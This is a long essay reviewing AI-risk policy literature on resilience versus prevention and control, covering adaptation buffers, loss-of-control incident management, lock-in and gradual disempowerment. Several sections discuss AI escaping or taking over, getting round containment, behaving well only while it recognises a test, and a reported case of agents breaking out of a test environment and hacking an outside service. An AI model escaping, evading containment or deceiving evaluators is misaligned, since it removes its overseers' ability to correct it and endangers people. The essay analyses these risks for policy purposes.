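Societal resilience is useful as a layer of defence because it can fail independently of the other layers. A hospital's paper records, for example, keep working whatever went wrong in a model's training. This advantage is lost if the defences run on similar AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI systems write, protect and test, argues that defence in depth relies on independence between layers. It cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, produced 48 programs from one specification. Many of the programs failed in the same ways. An AI tester may therefore overlook a flaw that an AI programmer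 introduced, even though the two look like separate layers.

### Restriction as a way to buy time

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between layers, but one layer can give another time to work. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, based a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She introduced the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

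Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She objects to doing this indefinitely. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

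It therefore matters whether a policy targets the most advanced models or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which may be enough for the same dangerous capability a few years later.

Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Modest restrictions, such as keeping new models private for a while, would delay wide availability, and better forecasts and tests would let defenders start preparing earlier. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

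A hypothetical timeline shows how restriction and defence depend on each other. Researchers forecast a dangerous hacking ability in month 0. It appears in the best models in month 6 and becomes widely available in month 18, which leaves a buffer of 12 months. Defences take 24 months to build.

| When defenders start | Extra delay from restrictions | Defences ready | Capability widely available | Months of exposure |
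|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the forecast | None | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 |
| At the forecast | 6 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 |
| At the forecast | 18 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 0 |
| At wide availability | None | Month 42 | Month 18 | 24 |
| At wide availability | 6 months | Month 48 | Month 24 | 24 |

Delaying the spread of the capability by six months removes all the exposure if defenders are already at work. If they start only once the capability has spread, the delay postpones the 24 months of exposure without shortening them. Restriction and resilience are therefore complements in this example, since each is worth more when the other is in place.

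This changes the purpose of a restriction from permanently denying attackers a capability to holding it back until defenders are ready, at which point the restriction should end. In the table, the last 12 months of an 18-month delay add no safety against this threat but keep the model from people with good uses for it. A legislature could tie the end of a restriction to a milestone, such as hospitals having replaced their most vulnerable software. That would also show whether anyone was using the delay to prepare.

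The strategy works only if the defences are feasible and the buffer is long enough. Toner warns that several threats might arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, and says she wouldn't like society's chances in that case. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

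### What the other layers miss

Buffers can also shrink without warning if someone finds a way to make already public models more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) studied such improvements in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Developers and regulators mostly test a model before its release and choose safeguards based on the results. But users can later give the model more computing power for each answer, build it into a system with tools and several agents, or combine it with restricted data. One technique for using extra computing power made Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

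Goemans and colleagues propose more layers to deal with this, including duties on firms that build powerful systems from other companies' models, limits on AI agents, and monitoring by cloud providers. All of these aim to make harm less likely, and all have gaps. For example, a cloud provider can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Resilience measures such as DNA screening can stop some of the threats that get past these layers, because they work no matter how an attacker obtained the capability.

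Resilience also covers harms that no test of a single model could reveal, such as trading agents setting off a financial crisis. The paper gives good evidence that capabilities grow after release, but it doesn't test whether resilience would contain the resulting harms. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other institutions took on more of the responsibility for preventing harm. However, the paper also supports keeping safeguards on models.

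Another gap is in coordination between organisations. AI companies have safety policies that specify which test results will trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on prevention within one company and treat each type of danger separately. They include no clear plan for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's servers but fails to improve itself further. In such a crisis, companies, regulators and infrastructure operators might be discussing their response for the first time.

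Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do and when. Suppose an AI company plans to shut down a compromised model immediately, while a hospital group plans to rely on that model during a cyberattack. Each plan is sensible by itself, and only someone who reads both will notice the conflict. The registry is meant to reveal such conflicts, and regular exercises would test the plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

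The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, are a partial precedent from public health. Mengesha concedes that countries still lag in carrying out those rules. He also accepts that prevention remains the best investment against existential risk, but he thinks an additional unit of effort may achieve more in coordination because so few people have worked on it.

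### Carelessness about the earlier layers

An extra layer of defence can do harm if people relax because of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards might reduce security. One of them might be an insider who helps attackers past several protections at once. Guards might also do less because they count on one another, and managers who feel safer might take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

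Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, listed further side effects and cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that such effects had occurred at some plants. But he replied that these arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

The product model shows how much carelessness would cancel that benefit. Suppose a resilience programme halves e from 0.5 to 0.25, and AI companies respond by testing their models less thoroughly. The programme still reduces the total risk as long as c, which starts at 0.1, stays below 0.2. But if the government announces the programme and never builds it, e stays at 0.5, and doubling c raises the total risk from 1% to 2%. Mengesha sees a similar danger in his own registry, since organisations might file plans they can't carry out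 and treat the paperwork as preparation.

Regulators can reduce this danger by keeping earlier safeguards in place until exercises show that the later layer works. Refusing to build resilience wouldn't make companies careful, because competition also gives them a reason to relax. Mengesha points to an Anthropic proposal under which a company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without them.

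### Choosing between layers

Another objection is that recommending every layer of defence doesn't set priorities among them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that critics may see their proposals as a patchwork that spreads resources too thinly. They reply that governments should prepare other layers before safeguards on models have clearly failed, because waiting would leave them unprepared. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't help a government decide how to divide its budget among the layers.

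Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a better answer because their rule ranks the options. Under it, a funder pays for whichever halving is cheapest, then compares prices again. People can use the rule without agreeing on the total risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can agree that a given sum would halve one chance but barely change another. They need to know what the money would achieve in each layer, but there is little evidence on that for AI. Where estimates are poor, Dung and Mai's advice is easier to follow, since an official can often tell that two defences depend on the same supplier or the same kind of model without knowing how often either fails.

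The rule can lead to opposite choices for different threats. Against phishing, model-level prevention is expensive and unreliable, so most of the next dollar might go to mail filters and staff training. Against a hostile AI that could overcome any response and hunt down survivors, g and e are both close to 1, so nearly all of the next dollar should go to prevention.

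## The case for putting prevention and control first

Some researchers think that the hostile AI just described, which could overcome any response, should shape AI policy as a whole. Their argument has four steps:

1. Recovery and adaptation need survivors who still have the power to act, and a second attempt in which they can use what they have learned.
2. Some outcomes of advanced AI would leave no survivors, or none who could ever regain control.
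3. For those outcomes a better capacity to recover is worthless, so only measures that make them less likely count.
4. Such outcomes are probable enough, or bad enough, that preventing them should come before other goals.

Critics mostly doubt that such outcomes are realistic, or that preventing them should take priority over everything else. The argument applies to resilience in the narrow sense of recovering and adapting, since the broad definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already includes measures that make a shock less likely.

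### Outcomes that allow no recovery

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth's intelligent life or to ruin its prospects drastically and permanently. A catastrophe can therefore be unrecoverable even if people survive it. A world regime that nobody could ever overthrow might leave billions of people alive but unable to act on what they had learned.

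Wildavsky's trial and error is a version of what Bostrom calls the reactive approach, in which people watch what happens, limit the damage and improve their safeguards before the next time. This approach fails "when there is no opportunity to learn from failure". Society then has to foresee the danger, win support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get its precautions right the first time. Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense only where people could predict what was coming. Bostrom agrees that few institutions can anticipate dangers well, and that clumsy attempts might increase the risk by giving governments an excuse for aggression or oppressive policing. He still prefers anticipation, because a danger can be fatal even when it is hard to predict.

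He ranks these risks above all others because so many people could live in the future. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would estimate that the same reduction saves 80 lives. That person could still put prevention first, but only if the risk is large and policy can reduce it by whole percentage points, each worth 80 million lives.

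Bostrom recommended reserves as a form of resilience against some of the smaller existential risks. He expected the larger ones to come from future technology, and thought foresight and global coordination mattered more for those.

### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. A government could have closed its physics departments, but somebody would have worked out the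 secret, and nobody could have collected all the glass and batteries.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million would do so, that is about 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

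By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most people could survive either, so the hypothesis doesn't by itself show that recovery would be impossible. The problem for resilience is that survivors of the easy bomb would remember how to make it, or rediscover it once they had glass and electricity again, so rebuilding would bring back the conditions for another collapse.

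Part of AI's danger comes from competition. Bostrom mentions a developer who has to choose between launching a superintelligent system before it is safe and losing the lead to a less careful rival. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but nobody knows which rung is the top one, and if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everybody.

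### How much weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They distinguish the time before such a system exists from the time after. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that people can observe their failures and learn from them only in the earlier period, because a failure in the later one kills the observer.

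In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses cases from engineering and war to dispute the common argument that AI's gradual improvement will allow plenty of attempts. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct faults after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. A plan for recovery can thus fail along with the thing it was meant to repair. In 1940 German battalions crossed into France one after another, which was gradual in a sense, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

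His main argument is that humanity can survive failed experiments only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but developers must rely on the results of those experiments when they build AI that could. The results may not carry over, just as someone who repays a ten-dollar loan may not be trustworthy with a billion dollars.

Some readers of the essay responded that this is really a disagreement about quantities: how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones? Some invented numbers show why the amount matters. Suppose a superintelligent system could have 20 fatal flaws. Tests on weaker systems reveal each flaw, and let developers fix it, with probability t. If a flaw slips through, society contains the resulting failure with probability r. If all of these events are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

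(1 − (1 − t)(1 − r))²⁰

| Flaws that testing catches (t) | No containment (r = 0) | Containment works half the time | Containment works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

Yudkowsky thinks that testing will miss a lot and that containment will fail against a superintelligence, which would put the world near the top left of the table. If containment worked even half the time, it would be well worth having. But the assumption of independence makes containment look better than it is, because an AI clever enough to exploit a flaw that nobody had noticed might also know how to get around the containment.

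One reader listed several people who had argued that developers can learn from earlier systems, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Another reader summarized their shared view. If a dangerous tendency appears early, researchers can study it in weaker systems, though the lessons might not carry over. If it appears only late, people could first get a lot of useful work from earlier AI systems.

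Other critics doubt that people could fail so completely. Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, denies that humanity is too weak to recover from the errors it makes in the normal course of science. The historical record can't show that he is right, because only a species that has survived its errors so far can consult it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep people alive could probably kill us, but argues that the book does too little to defend its later assumptions.

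### Three meanings of control

People who want control to come first may mean quite different things by it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restricting access to AI so that terrorists can't use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. It would do this by tracking chips and securing model weights, a plan that Toner criticised as a permanent policy.

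The case for this kind of nonproliferation is strongest when one small group could kill millions of people before any defence was ready. Suppose each group that has the capability also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 1%, and with 1,000 groups it is about 63%. Keeping the number of groups low is valuable even if the restriction eventually fails, because defenders can use each year without an attack to prepare. How long the restriction lasts depends on the ingredients, and Bostrom thinks restriction works well when they are rare but hardly at all when they are everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, while supporters of resilience deny that AI has any ingredient that can be controlled in the same way.

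Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to keep AI from rival great powers in this way, so they rely instead on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, no state would try to gain AI dominance because it would expect others to sabotage its project.

Control can also mean keeping AI systems under human direction, which is a separate problem from restricting access to them. A company could hide its best model from every outsider and still lose control of it. A model that anyone can download might do exactly what each user asks, even if the user is a terrorist.

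David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) uses "control" to mean steering technology in general, and describes a dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but knows too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. People who want to restrict AI now can argue that it will be harder to change later, while their opponents can argue that too little is known about its effects to decide what to restrict.

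Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions reversible. He preferred options that leave alternatives open and whose mistakes come to light quickly and do little harm. This is close to resilience, but it leads to prevention when a step cannot be undone. Someone who follows Collingridge should accept a law that temporarily delays the publication of a model's weights more readily than the open release of a model that might prove dangerous, because the law can be repealed but published weights cannot be recalled. The same reasoning counts against controls that would be hard to repeal.

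### Fast and slow losses of control

Whether people can recover from a loss of control depends on how it unfolds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses Bengio and colleagues' definition, in which nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher thinks the extremely costly cases need response plans. Where regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so those cases have to be prevented.

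A fast loss of control may not be permanent. Many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Such a cascade has no strategy behind it and should stop when someone disconnects the systems from one another. Even a highly capable AI that has just escaped may depend for a while on computers that people can identify. OpenAI's agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face did damage, but people survived to study the incident. Yudkowsky could answer that failures look like this until AI is strong enough to prevent anyone from studying them.

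A slow loss of control may be harder to reverse. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years while their staff lose skills and oversight weakens. Bernardi and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone intending harm. An organisation hands a decision to an AI system because it seems cheaper or better than a human manager. Later the system's work becomes so hard to check that the organisation needs another AI to audit it. There may never be an obvious moment to object, and people who eventually want control back may no longer know how to run the organisation themselves.

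People have plenty of time to respond to this kind of loss if they recognise it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. If a system still turned out to be harmful, a government agency could remove it from that role.

The argument for prevention is strongest for an AI that is both very capable and already established in many places. It is weaker for cascades and for systems with few resources. In slow capture, prevention and resilience are hard to separate, because maintaining human skills contributes to both.

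### Surviving the incident and the response

One of the two forms of resilience that Gruetzemacher distinguishes is meant to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones, by ensuring that people always have some physical means of stopping AI systems. He draws on RAND research suggesting that even a superintelligence would have to obey physical and mathematical limits. Security engineers might use those limits to close off the reliable routes to power, leaving an AI with uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it. Engineers would have to do this work before any incident, so it is a kind of prevention, and supporters of control could adopt it without giving up their argument.

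The other form protects society from the effects of its own response to an incident. To contain a dangerous AI, governments might have to interrupt services that it depends on, many of which people also need. In the worst cases, billions might lose reliable access to food, water or medical care. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would limit the harm from both the incident and the response, and would make leaders more willing to act.

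Suppose an AI might be about to kill all eight billion people, and a government could certainly stop it with a shutdown that would itself kill 400 million. A government minimising expected deaths would order the shutdown only if it thought the threat was at least 5% likely to be real. If better preparation reduced the shutdown's death toll to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. This supports Gruetzemacher's claim, but at that threshold 199 out of 200 shutdowns would be false alarms, and each would kill 40 million people.

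The value of being ready to shut things down thus depends heavily on detecting real threats, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework. He also says little about how countries would coordinate, although no single country could shut down an AI spread across borders. Nobody has tried his plan. Its most practical part is a set of automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These are fairly easy to adopt politically and easy to reset. They would do less against an AI actively trying to get around them, and the Viking lander illustrates why the emergency mechanism needs its own backup.

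He adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected people to contain it. That is possible, but assumes the AI weighs its chances much as a human enemy would.

### What control could cost

Bostrom is frank about how far control might have to go. To stop individuals from using a black ball, he imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would have to be in place beforehand, because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom admits that building the system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to activate it.

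He similarly worries that a strong global government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, there might be no other country left to try a better way. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that such a government would probably increase existential risk overall. *Democratising Risk* objects to a wider pattern in writing on the subject, in which an overwhelming duty to protect the long-term future comes to include "exceptional actions".

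The harms of control belong in the same calculation as the dangers it reduces. Suppose strict control lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 2% but creates a 4% risk of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the total risk rises from 5% to 6%, so control makes things worse. If tyranny is half as bad, the total falls to the equivalent of a 4% risk of extinction, so control is slightly better.

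Bostrom answers that careful design could reduce the danger of abuse. For example, a surveillance system could require several independent parties to agree before it operates, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. He also thinks a system built calmly could be safer than one that governments rush to build in fear after a few cities have been destroyed. He would start with much narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. Defenders of control can also draw on Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that a lack of control might concentrate power too, since a state that alone possessed superintelligence could use it to set up an unshakable totalitarian regime.

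These answers are more convincing for narrow controls than for putting collars on everyone. How narrow the controls can be depends on what it takes to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and MIRI, the research institute where they work, helped prepare a draft treaty. If superintelligence requires enormous data centres, inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. If someone could eventually build it with a few chips in a basement, as Toner expects for today's dangerous capabilities, enforcement would become far more intrusive.

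### What would settle the dispute

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares can't be tested. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats it as unproven. No experiment could confirm the final claim without killing everyone, but several of the assumptions behind it can be tested.

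Before training a new model, developers could list the serious failures they expect, based on their experience with the last one. Outsiders could then count the failures that weren't on the list. If the number kept falling as models became more capable, that would be evidence that lessons carry over. If each generation failed in new ways, Yudkowsky's argument would look stronger. Independent teams could also try to regain control of increasingly capable agents on an isolated network and record how often they succeeded. Governments could run exercises to find out how long hospitals and food suppliers could keep operating without the services that a shutdown might interrupt.

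A successful containment test would still leave some doubt, because an AI that recognised the test might behave well until it had more to gain. But if expert teams regularly failed to contain systems much weaker than a superintelligence, there would be little reason to expect them to contain stronger ones. A government could then justify delaying more capable systems without first settling how many future lives to count.

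## The objection that resilience can preserve a bad order

People who argue over prevention and recovery mostly agree that society's essential functions are worth keeping. Some social scientists are less sure, because a society can keep functioning while treating many of its members badly. A welfare office that wrongly refuses thousands of claims may still recover quickly from a cyberattack. Writers on the long-term future also worry that AI could make institutions, good or bad, so durable that nobody could ever replace them.

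### Adapting to harm instead of stopping it

In *Genealogies of resilience*, Walker and Cooper (2011) trace how Holling's idea spread from forests to banking, development aid and national security. Holling originally criticized managers who tried to take the same harvest from a forest or fishery every year. He wanted them to keep their options open and prepare for events that nobody had predicted. Walker and Cooper argue that when governments apply this advice to people, nobody has to answer for the causes of a crisis that nobody could predict or prevent, and the people exposed to it can only adapt.

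Walker and Cooper give the example of the American homeland security strategy of 2007, in which the government asked the public to accept "a certain level of risk as a permanent condition". The strategy covered terrorism, hurricanes and epidemics. Walker and Cooper point out that the government had begun to treat infrastructure as a security problem in the 1990s, during a wave of privatisation that had created some of the risk. The strategy also presented disasters as opportunities to remake cities, and the rebuilding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina left out many poor African Americans.

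Another example is *Roots of Resilience*, a 2008 report from the World Bank, two UN agencies and the World Resources Institute. It proposed that the rural poor build businesses based on local ecosystems so that they could withstand climate change and economic shocks, and it warned that no city in the developing world could absorb everyone who failed to adapt. Walker and Cooper saw this as a retreat from the older aim of raising poor countries to the living standards of rich ones.

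They attribute the success of resilience to its fit with the ideas of Friedrich Hayek, an economist who thought markets were too complex for any government to steer. This is the weaker part of their argument. Holling never cited Hayek, and a resemblance between two theories doesn't show that one made the other popular. Their own evidence from finance also counts against this explanation. After the 2007 crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared banks to ecosystems to argue for reforming regulation, so resilience can justify more government as well as less.

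Other critics focus on who has to adapt. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that governments can rule from a distance by getting people to govern themselves. People then become responsible for their own safety but gain no control over what threatens it. In development aid, Joseph argues, donors use their record of failed interventions as a reason to leave poorer states to cope, while still monitoring how well they do so. He accepts that resilience gives people real opportunities in everyday life, but objects that it denies them any influence over the wider causes. In an earlier article, Joseph associated this pattern particularly with the "Anglo-Saxon" understanding of resilience, so it may describe other countries less well.

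*From Resilience to Resourcefulness* (MacKinnon and Derickson, 2012) makes three objections to policies that ask towns and regions to be resilient. The first is that an ecological concept becomes conservative when people apply it to social relations. The second is that state agencies and experts, not residents, define resilience. The third is that the town is the wrong place to intervene, because the forces that determine what happens to it mostly operate at the scale of capitalism as a whole. A town can do little about a company's decision to close factories on three continents, however well it prepares.

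The phrase "essential functions" has a similar problem, because people disagree about what an institution is for. One person may think a border agency exists to protect refugees, and another may think it exists to turn them away. An official who promises to preserve the agency's function is therefore choosing between these views.

The political theorist Mark Neocleous goes further. According to *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*, he holds that resilience is by definition "against resistance", because it teaches people to endure oppression when they could fight it. This claim is too strong. The essay *Resilience is futile* criticises resilience for replacing safeguards with self-preservation, but it also quotes a fuel poverty campaigner who defends resilience because people "need some way to respond". Someone who can't afford heating needs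 a warm room this winter, whatever happens to energy policy. *Reworking Resilience* (2017) values the critique but says it can be overstated.

Coping and reform compete when they draw on the same budget or when successful coping removes the pressure for reform. A mail filter that stops most phishing might make voters less interested in regulating the companies whose models write the messages. But it might also give a firm's staff time to campaign for regulation. The critics have shown that policymakers often choose adaptation over reform, but not that adaptation usually makes reform less likely.

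### Who adapts to AI

The burden can move without appearing in anyone's accounts. In an invented example, a welfare office uses an AI tool that wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a year. The office could spend $300,000 on having staff check every refusal before it goes out, or $50,000 on teaching claimants how to appeal. If each wronged claimant spends 20 hours on an appeal and wins, the appeals take 40,000 hours, worth $600,000 at $15 an hour. The training saves the office $250,000 but costs society $350,000 more than the checks. Any claimants who are too ill to appeal, or who don't understand the letter, get nothing.

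Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law at Queen Mary University of London, expects many people to adapt to AI by learning how to phrase appeals and behave in ways that suit an algorithm (Barrio, 2026). He calls this coping, and thinks resilience requires the ability to step outside a system, question its premises and refuse its outcomes when they are unjust. He expects countries with strong institutions to be able to contest AI systems, while poorer ones may have to import them because they can't afford anything else at that scale. He wants transparency as a right, appeals that people without technical knowledge can use, liability that a victim can trace to someone, and public bodies that can audit and redesign these systems.

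His essay appears in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Of the 386 experts who answered a survey for it, some 45% thought people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, once AI was significantly more advanced, and about half expected more resilience than that. These are opinions, so they are better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what will happen. The report concludes that individual "grit" won't be enough and calls for an "institutions-first" agenda.

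The contributors assign responsibility differently. In the chapter *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, the data policy specialist Stefaan Verhulst compares AI with the debate over screen time, in which people had to limit their use of products that companies had designed to be hard to put down. He would change the products and the incentives behind them. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism, wants individuals to learn when to use AI and governments to support this with enforceable policy. He warns that people may feel more competent with a tool while they lose the underlying skill.

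*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) makes the best case for working on people directly, by collecting evidence that resilience can be trained. The effects are small, however. An analysis of 37 studies of workplace programmes found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. At later follow-ups the effect was 0.07, or about the 53rd percentile. None of this training was specific to AI.

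Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment with 199 people that tested an interface redesigned to make users think before accepting an AI's recommendation. Users relied less on bad advice, although they liked the new design less. The two results measure different things, so their sizes aren't comparable. But an employer can change an interface once for everybody, whereas training fades and each new employee needs it. This favours starting with institutions, and Liu and colleagues themselves want structural safeguards to set the limits within which people adapt.

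A tax on AI companies could pay for the welfare office's checks, but it wouldn't address Barrio's complaint, because a claimant who is fully compensated for the hours spent on an appeal still has no say in whether the office uses the tool.

### An order with no successors

The second criticism concerns lock-in, a state of society that has become very hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) how AI that could do everything people can do might allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Institutions have so far depended on people, who die, change their minds and disobey. Rulers leave successors with other plans, officials reinterpret the founding rules, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove each of these sources of change:

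1. **Storage.** The founders record their goals in far more detail than a written constitution allows. They might even preserve an AI system that understands what they wanted and can rule on cases they never considered.
2. **Copying.** The institution fills new posts with copies of AI systems that already have these goals, so it never has to win over a new generation. If a system starts to drift, the institution restores it from the original.
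3. **Enforcement.** AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They don't retire, and people who object can't stop the institution by withdrawing their labour.

If each human successor has a 95% chance of keeping the founder's goals, those goals have a 36% chance of surviving 20 successions and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. A computer can preserve digital records more reliably by comparing copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption between checks, the chance of losing the correct version is about 3 in a million with three copies and about 1 in 29 billion with seven.

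These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but one intruder with access to all seven could change them all, just as one faulty update can close every hospital that installs it. Even a perfect record is of little use unless AI systems reliably act on it, and developers can't yet guarantee that they will.

Eliminating the risk from succession isn't enough to make a regime permanent. A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. If half of that risk comes from succession, removing it extends the average to 100 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to keep the combined risk from everything else, including invasion, sabotage and civil war, to one in a million per year. Finnveden and colleagues therefore make their boldest claim about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up and armed. A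 dictator with hostile neighbours would be much less secure, even with a loyal AI army.

They argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It need not be bad, since the same methods could protect a constitution that guarantees everyone's rights. The difficulty for resilience is that these methods are also familiar ways to make a system resilient. Offline copies, spare capacity and quick repairs would help a tyranny survive a revolution just as they would help a hospital survive an attack.

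### Losing influence while everything works

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need writers and readers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want. This can happen even if each replacement is sensible in itself and people keep all their formal rights.

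A government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose nearly 6% of a year's revenue in a month-long general strike, so it has good reason to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later replaced most of this income and wages supplied only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost it less than 1%. Hospitals might still treat as many patients as before the change, and the electricity would stay on. The engineers' measure of lost resilience, which adds up lost service in percent-days, would then be zero.

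Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI systems that produce most of the news can influence what voters think of those laws. Antoine Vergne, who organises citizens' assemblies, makes a similar point in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's chapter on institutions. He uses Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's term "intelligence curse" to describe a society whose elites need neither the consent nor the productivity of the majority.

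This differs from the "slow capture" that Gruetzemacher described, in which staff forget how to run their organisations. Drills can preserve a skill, but a skill gives people little bargaining power if nobody needs them to use it.

People do have other sources of influence. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil, which requires few workers, and stayed democratic. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which supports Vergne's advice to create citizen oversight of AI early. He expects oversight to be far harder to add once AI systems are part of a country's infrastructure.

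### Restoring or transforming

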